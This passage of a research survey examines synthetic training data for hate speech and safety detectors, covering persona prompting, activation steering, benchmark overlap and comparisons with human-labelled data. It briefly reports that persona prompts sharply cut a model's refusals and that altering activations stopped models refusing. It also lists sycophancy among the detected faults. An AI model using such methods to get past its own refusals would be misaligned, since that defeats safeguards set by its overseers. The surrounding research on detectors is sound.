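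The researchers chose the four-vote rule by testing the judges on HateXplain, a collection of human posts from Twitter and Gab. The rule had an F1 of 82.1%, barely above the 81.8% of the best single judges. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless posts. Requiring five votes would have cut that to about 13% but lowered recall from 92% to 79%. A classifier trained on the four-vote labels may therefore flag too many harmless posts.

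Other model judges err in the same direction. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini label 7,838 model-written texts that people had already labelled. It agreed with the people 86% of the time, but it called about 18% of the harmless texts hateful and only 7% of the hateful texts harmless. It was also much less reliable on texts about Asian and black people (F1 of about 0.75) than on texts about Christians (0.96). Such errors could give a training set worse labels for some groups even if it has the same number of texts about each.

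Zhang and colleagues checked their labels by having three people read each of 400 texts. The majority of readers agreed with the six judges on 87% of the texts. The judges matched the readers on 276 of the 281 texts where all three readers agreed, so they matched the majority on only about 72 of the other 119. The judges are evidently good at easy cases but can't settle those on which people disagree. In the full collection, about one in eight of the texts labelled harmless had two or three votes for "hateful".

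For the training set, the researchers took up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts about each group. There were enough texts for every group except atheists, with 872 hateful texts, and heterosexual people, with 854. Exactly half the texts about each group are hateful, so the group's name does not predict the label.

### Did personas make the texts more varied?

The average cosine distance between two of GPT-4o-mini's texts was 0.42 without personas and 0.58 with them. Personas that were farther apart also tended to produce texts that were farther apart, with a rank correlation of 0.61.

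The first comparison may be unfair to direct requests. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of them, compared with 30% of requests with a persona. The researchers don't explain what they did with refusals when they measured diversity. If they kept the refusals, the stock phrases would have made the direct output look repetitive. If they removed them, they measured only the output from the few direct requests that the model accepted, which may have been unusual.

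An independent test found a smaller benefit. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave two large models 100 creative writing tasks and 100 personas. They measured variety partly by how much the output could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio of original to compressed size fell from 2.36 without personas to 2.27 with detailed ones, a slight gain in variety. Personas cut down to a short phrase, such as a job title, did almost as well (2.30), and so did asking for shorter answers without a persona (2.29). A measure of similarity in meaning didn't change.

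Kambhatla and colleagues found that only larger models benefited from personas. This matters for *PersonaHate* because five of its eight generators are small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they wrote about 95% of the hateful texts. *PersonaHate* compared generation with and without personas only for GPT-4o-mini.

In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini produced hateful text 21.3% of the time with personas from 4chan and 6.8% with personas from PersonaHub, but the PersonaHub texts were more varied. These rates can't describe all of the model's output, because only 3.6% of it was counted as hateful in the main results. They probably come from a different sample or a looser voting rule.

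### HateBenchSet and the habits of each generator

One of the four benchmarks for the finished classifiers is model-written. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write about the same 34 groups from six fixed prompts, with and without their safeguards. Dropping refusals left 7,838 texts, named HateBenchSet. At least two people labelled each text, and a third settled disagreements.

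Existing classifiers did much worse on some models' texts than on others'. Perspective's macro F1 was 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.621 on GPT-4's. One cause was profanity, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, often to emphasize praise of a group, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly allowed 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. When Becker and colleagues repeated the tests in 2026, the gap remained, even for a newer OpenAI moderation model.

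These habits can become spurious features if a generator writes more texts with one label than the other. In HateBenchSet, 72% of GPT-3.5's texts are hateful, compared with 31% of GPT-4's, so a classifier trained on the set could gain accuracy by recognising GPT-4's style.

*PersonaHate* has the same imbalance. Its three commercial models wrote about 5% of the hateful texts in the full collection and 23% of the harmless ones. If the researchers sampled the training texts without regard to which model wrote them, only about 19% of those by commercial models are hateful, compared with 55% of those by open models. A classifier could learn that polished prose from a commercial model is probably harmless. Balancing the labels within each model's texts, as the researchers did within each group, would remove this clue, but the commercial models wrote few hateful texts to use.

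Newer models may make hateful text harder to generate. Becker and colleagues reran the *HateBench* prompts and got no hateful texts from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5 nano or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Still, varied style is also useful for testing what GPT-4's swearing revealed, and HateBenchSet is only somewhat less varied in meaning than *PersonaHate*. The average cosine distance between two hateful texts about the same group is 0.51 in HateBenchSet and 0.58 in *PersonaHate*. But distance alone is a poor guide to quality, since the generator with the highest distance was OPT, an old model whose output includes stray fragments of forum posts.

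### Results on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on HateBenchSet and three human-written collections: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech, and Davidson, a 2017 set of tweets. They compared their classifiers with existing ones, including LFTW-RoBERTa, from Vidgen and colleagues' project, and Cardiff-RoBERTa, which researchers at Cardiff University trained on human tweets. The table gives F1 for hateful texts in percent. The last column averages the scores on the three human-written collections.

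| Classifier | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | HateBenchSet | All four | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa, then *PersonaHate* | 69.2 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, then *PersonaHate* | 74.1 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 87.1 | 79.0 | 76.3 |
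| RoBERTa, *PersonaHate* only | 66.7 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 87.1 | 74.6 | 70.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3, *PersonaHate* only | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 88.9 | 77.5 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 69.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 78.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, then *PersonaHate* | 77.1 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 89.2 | 79.7 | 76.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B improved most among the classifiers in the table, from 70.7% to 78.4%, and by the same 7.7 points on the human-written benchmarks. Before this training it worked from an instruction alone, so almost any labelled data might have helped it. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, went from 9.1% to 67.4%, a gain that mostly reflects how badly it did the task before training.

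LFTW-RoBERTa and Cardiff-RoBERTa had already been trained on human data, so they are a better test of whether persona texts add anything. Their averages over all four benchmarks rose by 2.1 and 0.5 points, respectively. On human-written posts alone, LFTW-RoBERTa's average stayed the same and Cardiff-RoBERTa's fell by 0.8 points. Both overall gains came from HateBenchSet, the benchmark most similar to the new training data because models wrote both sets of texts about the same 34 groups.

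#### Classifiers that had trained on the benchmarks

The human-trained classifiers also had an advantage that the table doesn't show. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combines 13 collections as training data, including Davidson and the Twitter parts of HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech. The model card for Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-hate-latest*, the version of Cardiff-RoBERTa used in these tests, lists the same 13.

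The overlap is largest for Davidson. Antypas and Camacho-Collados put about 4,360 of its tweets into their training and tuning data, while Zhang and colleagues tested on 5,593. Up to 78% of the test tweets may therefore have been in Cardiff-RoBERTa's training or tuning data, which would explain both its score of 90.8% on Davidson and the drop after further training on other texts. Vidgen and colleagues also trained their first classifier on 11 older collections, including Davidson, and kept those collections in later rounds.

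The comparison is closer without Davidson. On the other two human-written benchmarks, LFTW-RoBERTa averages 69.6%. RoBERTa, the same underlying architecture, averages 68.3% when trained only on *PersonaHate*, and the stronger DeBERTa-v3 averages 71.1%. Training RoBERTa on synthetic texts came within 1.3 points of training it on Vidgen and colleagues' human-written texts plus some 469,000 older posts. *PersonaHate* had a small advantage of its own, since the researchers had used HateXplain to set their voting rule.

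#### The missing human training set

None of the comparisons uses a human-written training set of the same size as *PersonaHate*. LFTW-RoBERTa and Cardiff-RoBERTa differ from the new classifiers in the amount of data, its age, its labels and its definition of hate. A cleaner experiment would have the same six judges label 67,452 human-written posts, then train the same models on them. Some of *PersonaHate*'s success may be due to the judges. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 79.7% and 80.8% on the four benchmarks when prompted directly, so a small classifier trained on their votes is partly learning to copy strong classifiers. The small classifier is still useful because it is faster. DeBERTa-v3 handles 520 texts a second, about 100 times as many as GPT-4o-mini.

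The tests also leave out the posts that are hardest to classify. To get two classes, the researchers removed posts that people had labelled offensive but not hateful, which cut Davidson from 24,783 tweets to 5,593. A classifier that treats every insult as hate speech would therefore not be penalized for misclassifying the removed tweets. The paper reports no false positive rates, so the effect of the judges' readiness to flag posts is unknown. The researchers don't offer the data as a replacement for human-written benchmarks, because human posts reflect the customs and context of real sites.

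### Groups, generators and personas at a fixed size

Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on smaller datasets to test whether variety helps independently of quantity. The table gives average F1 over the four benchmarks and five training runs.

| Training texts | Groups | Generators | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4 |
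| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4 |

Using eight generators instead of one added 6.3 points with 2,000 texts and 4.0 with 10,000. Covering all 34 groups added 1.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. The paper's discussion gives different figures for the same experiments, including 67.6 instead of 64.5 in the first row and a much larger benefit from groups at 10,000 texts, but in both versions adding generators helped more than adding groups. The benefit of variety evidently outweighed any harm from the generators' uneven labels.

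The paper also reports a significant gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups. That figure compares 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34, so it mixes the effect of coverage with that of size. Another set of results has a similar problem, because the training set grows from 20,000 to 67,000 texts as the groups increase from 10 to 34. The average rises from 74.3 to 77.6 in that set. But 10,000 texts about only five groups gave 76.4, which is higher than the 74.3 from 20,000 texts about 10 groups, so more groups and more texts don't reliably produce a better classifier.

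No training experiment varied the personas. The researchers could have trained classifiers on equally many texts from the same generators without personas, or with 20 personas instead of 2,285. There is evidence that personas change what models write, but no evidence that this improves the classifiers.

### Updating a classifier for new topics

Synthetic data may be most useful when a new target of abuse appears and few labelled posts exist. Zhang and colleagues used 200 personas to generate texts on six topics, including anti-Asian hate, ageism, masks, vaccines and the attack on the US Capitol. They kept 540 texts, half of them hateful. On a separate benchmark about these topics, further training on the texts raised overall F1 from 61.0% to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.1% to 72.7% for Cardiff-RoBERTa. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the commercial models without such training, scored 69.8%.

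Part of this gain may come from learning the benchmark's definition of hate. Among posts labelled hateful, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of those about masks and 1% of those about the Capitol, although it almost always gave a valid answer. Mask wearers and people who refuse masks are not protected groups, so a model that applies the usual definition of hate speech should leave many insults about masks unflagged. Further training can teach a classifier to flag these insults, but that helps only sites whose rules forbid them.

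## Steered and prompted generations as training data for safety detectors

A developer who prompts a model for harmful text depends on the model to comply. Activation steering removes the need for a harmful request by changing the model's internal activations while it answers an ordinary prompt. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested steered responses as training data for detectors of four faults in a model's answers: unfaithfulness to a supplied document, toxicity, hallucination, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. Most steered data did worse than prompted data, including all of it for toxicity, but the best steered data did better for the other three faults.

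### How steering works

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, or activation vector, for each word or part of a word. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the activations for two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate", subtracts one from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes something else. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference over many pairs of examples:

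v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

h ← h + λv

Here xᵢ⁺ is an example with the fault, xᵢ⁻ is one without it, h is the activation vector at a given layer, and λ is the strength of the steering. Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, and the vectors averaged (3, 1) for toxic examples and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Then v is (2, 1), and steering at strength 0.5 moves an activation of (2, 2) to (3, 2.5).

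Deshpande and colleagues used 128 randomly matched pairs for each fault. The matching doesn't affect the steering vector v, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. However, v captures every average difference between the two sets of examples, including those unrelated to the fault. If the toxic examples mentioned one social group more often, steering could make the model mention that group more often too.

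The researchers computed v in four ways: as the average difference, as that difference scaled to length one, as the weights of a logistic regression, and with a more elaborate method, the Recursive Feature Machine. In the main experiments they steered every layer.

### Replacing the violating examples

The steered generator was the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from 2024. It wrote new responses to the prompts in each training set to replace the original violating responses, while the compliant responses stayed the same. The unfaithfulness set had 681 violating and 2,735 compliant responses, the toxicity set had 1,500 of each, and the other two had about 810 of each. The researchers then trained Mistral 7B to judge whether a response had the fault, and tested it on unseen original responses.

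The researchers trained two other detectors for each fault. One used the original data and served as a practical ceiling. (Not all the original data is human-written, since the unfaithful answers came from language models.) The other used responses from a model told to produce the fault, with instructions they had refined over four to six rounds.

Bad synthetic data becomes apparent when it replaces the original data. When the researchers instead added steered responses to the original data, even poor ones produced detectors about as good as those trained on the original data alone. Adding data matters more when real violations are very rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* that adding model-written examples could help about as much as doubling the number of real positive examples, though adding too many hurt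 performance.

Steering also needs some real violations. The researchers used 128 per fault to compute the vectors and another 100 to choose settings. They did not train a detector on those 228 examples alone, so it is unclear whether steering helps a developer who already has them.

### Measuring the generated text

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each response's success from 1 to 5, based on how strongly it showed the fault. A reward model, which is trained to score responses, rated coherence. The researchers measured diversity within a response by how far it runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, and diversity across a set of responses with two measures defined in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024).

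The first, n-gram diversity, is calculated on all the texts joined together. For each sequence length from one to four words, it is the number of different sequences divided by the total number, and the four results are then added. The second, the compression ratio, is the original size of the texts divided by their compressed size. A compressor replaces repeated phrases with short references, so a high ratio means a repetitive set. Kambhatla and colleagues also used this ratio to compare texts written with and without personas.

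Suppose one pair of sycophantic replies contains "you are right" twice, and another pair contains "you are right" and "that sounds good". Suppose also that a reference to an earlier phrase takes up two characters.

| Measure | Same reply twice | Two different replies |
|---|---|---|
| Different single words | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Different two-word sequences | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Different three-word sequences | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
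| Different four-word sequences | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| n-gram diversity | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Compression ratio | 27/16 = 1.7 | 30/30 = 1.0 |

Both measures make longer texts look less diverse. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a sample of news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, but their first three sentences alone had a ratio of 2.37. Deshpande and colleagues cut long responses to the median length of their set, which only partly solves the problem.

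As the researchers increased the steering strength from 0.1 to 1.0, success rose and coherence fell. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when steering a model towards different types of question. Diversity across the set of responses, measured by compression, fell sharply in seven of the eight combinations of fault and model, all except sycophancy with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Diversity within a response fell less, and hardly changed for unfaithfulness and toxicity.

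The other model was a 32-billion-parameter OLMo, which usually gave a worse balance of success, coherence and diversity than the smaller model. Its responses grew longer with stronger steering, so length may explain part of its apparent loss of diversity. The researchers did not train any detectors on its output.

### How the detectors did

Many of the earlier experiments can't distinguish a better classifier from one that flags more texts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a random violating response a higher score than a random compliant one, with ties counting as half. If two violating responses score 0.9 and 0.6 and two compliant ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the violating response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing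 gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The researchers trained detectors on data from the four methods, each at seven strengths from 0.4 to 1.0, for a total of 28 runs per fault and 112 overall.

| Fault | Original data | Prompted data | Best steered data | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
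| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

No synthetic set matched the original data. For unfaithfulness, the best steered data closed about half of the gap between prompted and original data. For sycophancy, it closed only a fifth, and the detector was still far worse than one trained on the original data. For hallucination, there was little room for improvement because prompted data already worked almost perfectly.

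In all, 29 of the 112 runs beat prompting. For unfaithfulness, the researchers also steered one layer at a time with the length-one vector. They count 12 wins in these 24 runs, which brings the total to 41 of 136, but their published scores show only 11 wins in the 24. Steering every layer with the same kind of vector beat prompting in all seven runs.

The comparison in the table is biased towards steering, because it sets steering's best of 28 test scores against a single prompted run. A developer would have to choose among the steered sets without seeing the test scores. Choosing the detector with the highest validation score would still have beaten prompting for unfaithfulness and sycophancy, but for hallucination it would have scored 0.988, just below prompting.

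The sycophancy result is also less certain than it looks. Every published test score for sycophancy and hallucination is a multiple of 0.0002, which is consistent with a test of 50 violating and 50 compliant responses. With a test that small, a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, and the 0.002 lead for hallucination amounts to five of the 2,500 possible pairs of a violating and a compliant response.

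AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use. *HalluPeer* (2026), for example, trained a detector on scientific peer reviews into which Qwen3-32B had inserted hallucinations. On 1,161 real reviews, the detector caught all 20 genuine hallucinations that annotators had found, but its false positive rate of 22.1% meant roughly 250 false alarms, or about 13 for every genuine case.

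### Why more violations can make a worse detector

For all four faults, the data with higher success ratings tended to produce worse detectors, even though a higher rating should mean fewer wrong labels. This is probably because strong steering also damages the text. A garbled answer to a factual question can count as a severe hallucination, but real hallucinations are usually fluent, so a detector that has learned to flag garbled text will miss them.

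The scores for the plain average-difference vector fit this explanation. For unfaithfulness, AUROC fell from 0.693 at strength 0.4 to 0.569 at strength 1.0. For hallucination, it fell from 0.988 at strength 0.4 to about 0.65 at strengths of 0.7 and above.

The replacement design makes such damage more harmful because every violating example came from the steered model and every compliant one came from the original collection. Any pattern that steering introduced, such as a stock phrase or an unusual length, would therefore predict the label in training but not in the test. Prompted data had a similar weakness, since the instructions limited responses to two to five sentences, depending on the fault. That limit could explain part of steering's advantage over prompting.

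Weak steering, by contrast, can leave a response compliant. The researchers describe no step for removing these failed generations, so any that occurred would have gone into the training data labelled as violations. With the length-one vector, AUROC for sycophancy rose from 0.657 at strength 0.4 to 0.781 at 0.6, perhaps because more of the labels were correct, and then levelled off.

Stronger steering barely raised the success ratings for toxicity, so the toxicity data may have contained wrong labels at every strength. The detectors still reached an AUROC of about 0.81. Mistral may already have been able to recognize toxicity well enough, or the detector may have picked up the label from the prompt, which it also reads. Training on unsteered responses with the same labels would have shown how much the steering contributed.

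Getting a model to write toxic text doesn't guarantee that the text will be varied. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) altered models' activations to stop them refusing, but the altered models kept repeating the same insults.

### How well the quality measures predict performance

Training a detector for every setting is expensive, so Deshpande and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose one. They recommend the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity:

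3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

F1 combines precision and recall in the same way. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25, so a setting that produces very repetitive text gets a low combined score even if it scores well on the other two measures.

The table shows how each measure correlates with AUROC across the 28 runs for each fault. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

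| Measure | Unfaithfulness | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.57 | −0.41 | −0.77 | −0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.60 | −0.69 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Harmonic mean of success and coherence | −0.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| With compression-based diversity added | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| With n-gram diversity added | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Adding diversity makes the correlation positive for every fault, but still weak. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in AUROC, and 0.27 for about 7%. Even if the 28 runs were independent, an observed correlation of 0.27 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring strengths produce similar text, so the runs are not independent.

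Coherence alone predicts performance much better for three of the faults, but for sycophancy, more coherent data goes with worse performance. The most coherent sycophancy data may have come from steering too weak to produce the fault. A developer working on a new fault can't know in advance which pattern will apply, which is the best argument for using the harmonic mean.

Some of the stronger correlations may mostly reflect the difference between broken and usable text. For hallucination, four runs with the plain vector had an AUROC of about 0.65, and the other 24 runs had at least 0.938. A measure could correlate strongly with AUROC by identifying those four runs, without helping a developer choose among the rest.

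The harmonic mean also favors moderate steering because the researchers rescaled each measure so that the worst setting in a series got 0 and the best got 1. If success rises and coherence falls steadily as steering gets stronger, the weakest setting gets 0 for success and the strongest gets 0 for coherence, so both get a harmonic mean of 0. That suits faults where moderate steering works best, but with the plain vector, the weakest setting gave the best detector for both unfaithfulness and hallucination.

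In the 24 single-layer runs, the harmonic mean correlated with AUROC at 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the measure of diversity. This result is more encouraging, but the runs cover only unfaithfulness and one kind of vector.

### Which kinds of diversity help

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, steered models towards human-like writing in 11 languages, using the difference between human-written texts and their back-translations. Steering early layers made the generated texts more varied in most cases, though less often with the largest Gemma model. When they trained sentiment and topic classifiers on these texts, average F1 rose in 43 of 44 combinations of language and model if they tuned the steering strength separately for each language and task, and in 35 if they used one strength for each model.

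Their design used the prompt to set the label and steered every class alike, so the side effects of steering could not reveal which class a text belonged to. This avoids a weakness of the safety experiments, which steered only the violating class.

Variety in style can weaken such clues. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, generated conversations to train classifiers to identify what a customer wants, such as changing a booking. Varying the style, for example between polite questions and short keywords, helped more than varying the topic. They think varying the style stops the classifier from associating a writing style with a particular request.

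For harmful requests, variety of content may matter more than variety of wording. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to questions about robbery and another to requests for help cheating on a test. The researchers measured a training set's coverage as the share of relevant features in a large reference collection that also appeared in the set. They then had a model write examples of the missing features.

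The performance of toxicity detectors had a correlation of 0.95 with coverage, but correlated only weakly with ordinary measures of variety in words, grammar and meaning. If the same holds for steered responses, it would help explain why adding n-gram diversity improved the harmonic mean so little. A set that covers many kinds of violation can have wording no more varied than a set that covers only a few.

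A high correlation across different datasets could still have another cause, especially as Li and colleagues designed their own method to maximise coverage. They have better evidence from an experiment that fixed the number of synthetic examples at 200. Detectors improved as the examples covered more of the missing features, so the quantity of synthetic data can't explain the improvement.

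## How the value of synthetic examples changes with quantity and task

In small training sets, synthetic examples can be about as useful as human-labelled ones. As the sets grow, human data usually keep improving a classifier after synthetic data have stopped helping. The advantage of human data also tends to be larger on tasks where people disagree about the right label, as they often do with hate speech. Most of the evidence comes from tasks unrelated to harm, and in the main study of toxic text, results varied widely between datasets.

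### When more synthetic examples stop helping

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, compared synthetic and human-labelled data in 11 languages, including English, German, Welsh and Telugu. The classifiers had to identify a text's sentiment, its topic (from seven options), or what the user of a voice assistant wanted (from ten). A fourth task, sarcasm detection, was in English only. None of the tasks concerned harmful language.

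Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote the synthetic texts from a prompt containing ten human-written examples. It then checked its own output, and the researchers read some of it. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on training sets of increasing size, with 20 runs per size. They also tried three smaller language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B), either putting examples in their prompts or training them further.

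XLM-RoBERTa did about equally well when trained on human or synthetic data with up to about 100 examples, although the paper's conclusion gives a limit closer to 50. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human data but levelled off with synthetic data. At 400 examples, accuracy was higher with human data by up to 5 points in English and German and up to 10 points in the other languages. Results were also steadier with human data, and fewer runs failed completely.

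When a task has ten labels, a hundred examples is only ten per label. The synthetic data also depended on human labels. If each prompt's ten examples all had the same label, as the prompt's wording suggests, generating data for the voice assistant task required 100 human-labelled texts. Pecher and colleagues did nothing to encourage variety, so low diversity may have caused some of the levelling off, and better prompts might delay it.

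On sarcasm, XLM-RoBERTa trained on synthetic examples beat Llama 3 70B's own classifications by 12 points of macro F1. Adding more examples made no noticeable difference with either kind of data, and human data stayed ahead by up to 4 points. The experiment used only 200 synthetic examples for this task, so it didn't test the effect of a larger set.

In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) compared human-labelled and model-written training data on ten tasks, including detecting offensive language in Danish and condescension in social media posts. For each task, they started with a tenth of a human-labelled set of up to 5,000 texts and added, in steps, either the remaining human-labelled texts or new ones from GPT-4 or Llama 2 70B. On the two tasks close to harm detection, offensive language and condescension, human data worked better even when the sets were small.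 Llama 2 produced no Danish texts for the offensive language task.

Synthetic data did better than added human texts on two tasks with many labels, some of them rare. Some of the advantage may have come from label balance, because the researchers balanced the labels before generating the synthetic data, while the human texts kept their natural proportions. Balancing was not enough to make synthetic data the better choice for detecting offensive language in Danish, where the labels were also unbalanced.

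A few human-written examples can make a mostly synthetic training set much more useful. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used eight fact verification and question answering datasets and replaced increasing shares of the human examples with examples from GPT-3.5, keeping the training set the same size. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. Models trained on 5,000 examples performed reliably better when 125 of the examples were human-written than when none were.

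To estimate what a human example was worth, Ashok and May fitted a curve to the results from purely synthetic sets:

y = a₀ + a₁ log(x)

Here x is the number of synthetic examples, y is performance, and a₀ and a₁ are constants. On this curve, every doubling of the data improves performance by the same amount, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 examples helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. On one inference dataset, adding 200 human examples helped about as much as adding 17,000 synthetic ones. At that rate, a human example would be worth up to about 85 times the price of a synthetic one. On FEVER, a fact verification dataset, the median estimate was that only 237 synthetic examples would match 200 human ones.

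### Tasks where people disagree

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested whether synthetic data work less well on subjective tasks. They showed 54 crowdworkers pairs of classification tasks and asked which task in each pair was more objective, meaning that clear features of the text determine the label, without personal interpretation. They used the 540 answers to rank ten tasks by subjectivity. When the answers formed a cycle (A more subjective than B, B than C, and C than A), they treated the tasks as equally subjective.

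GPT-3.5 then wrote 3,000 texts for each label, either from instructions alone or with a few real examples in the prompt. The researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and synthetic texts and tested them on real ones. The table gives BERT's macro F1 in percent, with the more objective tasks at the top.

| Task | Real texts | Synthetic, instructions only | Synthetic, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
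| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relations between people, places or things | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Financial sentiment | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
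| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

When the prompt contained only instructions, classifiers trained on synthetic data scored an average of 5.5 points lower than those trained on real data on the top four tasks, and 27.4 points lower on the other six. Adding real examples to the prompt cut these gaps to about 4 and 11 points. On irony, however, classifiers trained on synthetic texts written with examples scored 9 points higher than those trained on real texts. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is good at this kind of informal creative writing.

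Subjectivity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the sarcasm data, every headline from the satirical site The Onion counts as sarcastic and every headline from HuffPost as sincere. A classifier trained on the real headlines can therefore do well on the test headlines by learning each site's style, a spurious feature that GPT-3.5's headlines would not necessarily reproduce. Something similar may have happened with humour, where crowdworkers agreed on the labels barely more often than chance, yet the classifier trained on real texts scored 97%. Financial sentiment may have been hard because it requires specialist knowledge.

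Comparing texts within the same task avoids some of these problems. Crowdworkers labelled a sample of test texts for each task, and the researchers measured agreement on each text as the share of workers who chose the most common label. If four of five workers call a tweet ironic, its agreement is 0.8. In eight of the ten tasks, the accuracy of BERT trained on synthetic data rose as the researchers limited the test to texts with higher agreement. BERT trained on real data usually showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

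Li and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about synthetic data for hate speech, although they did not test it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that annotators often disagree even when they have detailed guidelines. Labelling is harder when they must separate hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy, as with an angry post about immigration rules. A model asked for hateful and harmless posts may write mostly clear cases, leaving the classifier few borderline posts to learn from. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) found some evidence of this in another subjective task. Texts that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote for emotions included no hard-to-learn examples, although its texts for sentiment resembled human data in difficulty.

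*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model annotators tend to agree with one another more than people do, so their labels can make a disputed post look clear-cut. The six model judges in *PersonaHate*, for example, were reliable mainly on texts where the human readers were unanimous.

It is unclear where hate speech would fall in Li and colleagues' ranking. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives an agreement score of 0.46 for HateXplain, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues' workers scored 0.51 on news topics and 0.06 on humour, which would put HateXplain near the objective end. But the annotators and instructions differed, so the scores are not directly comparable.

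### Toxicity classifiers trained only on synthetic data

In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) tested whether synthetic data could replace real data for detecting toxic language. They used four English hate speech datasets, one German dataset of toxic comments, and one English dataset of patronising and condescending language. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 Curie, a smaller version of OpenAI's 2020 model, on the toxic texts and another on the harmless ones. Each copy generated at least 40,000 texts.

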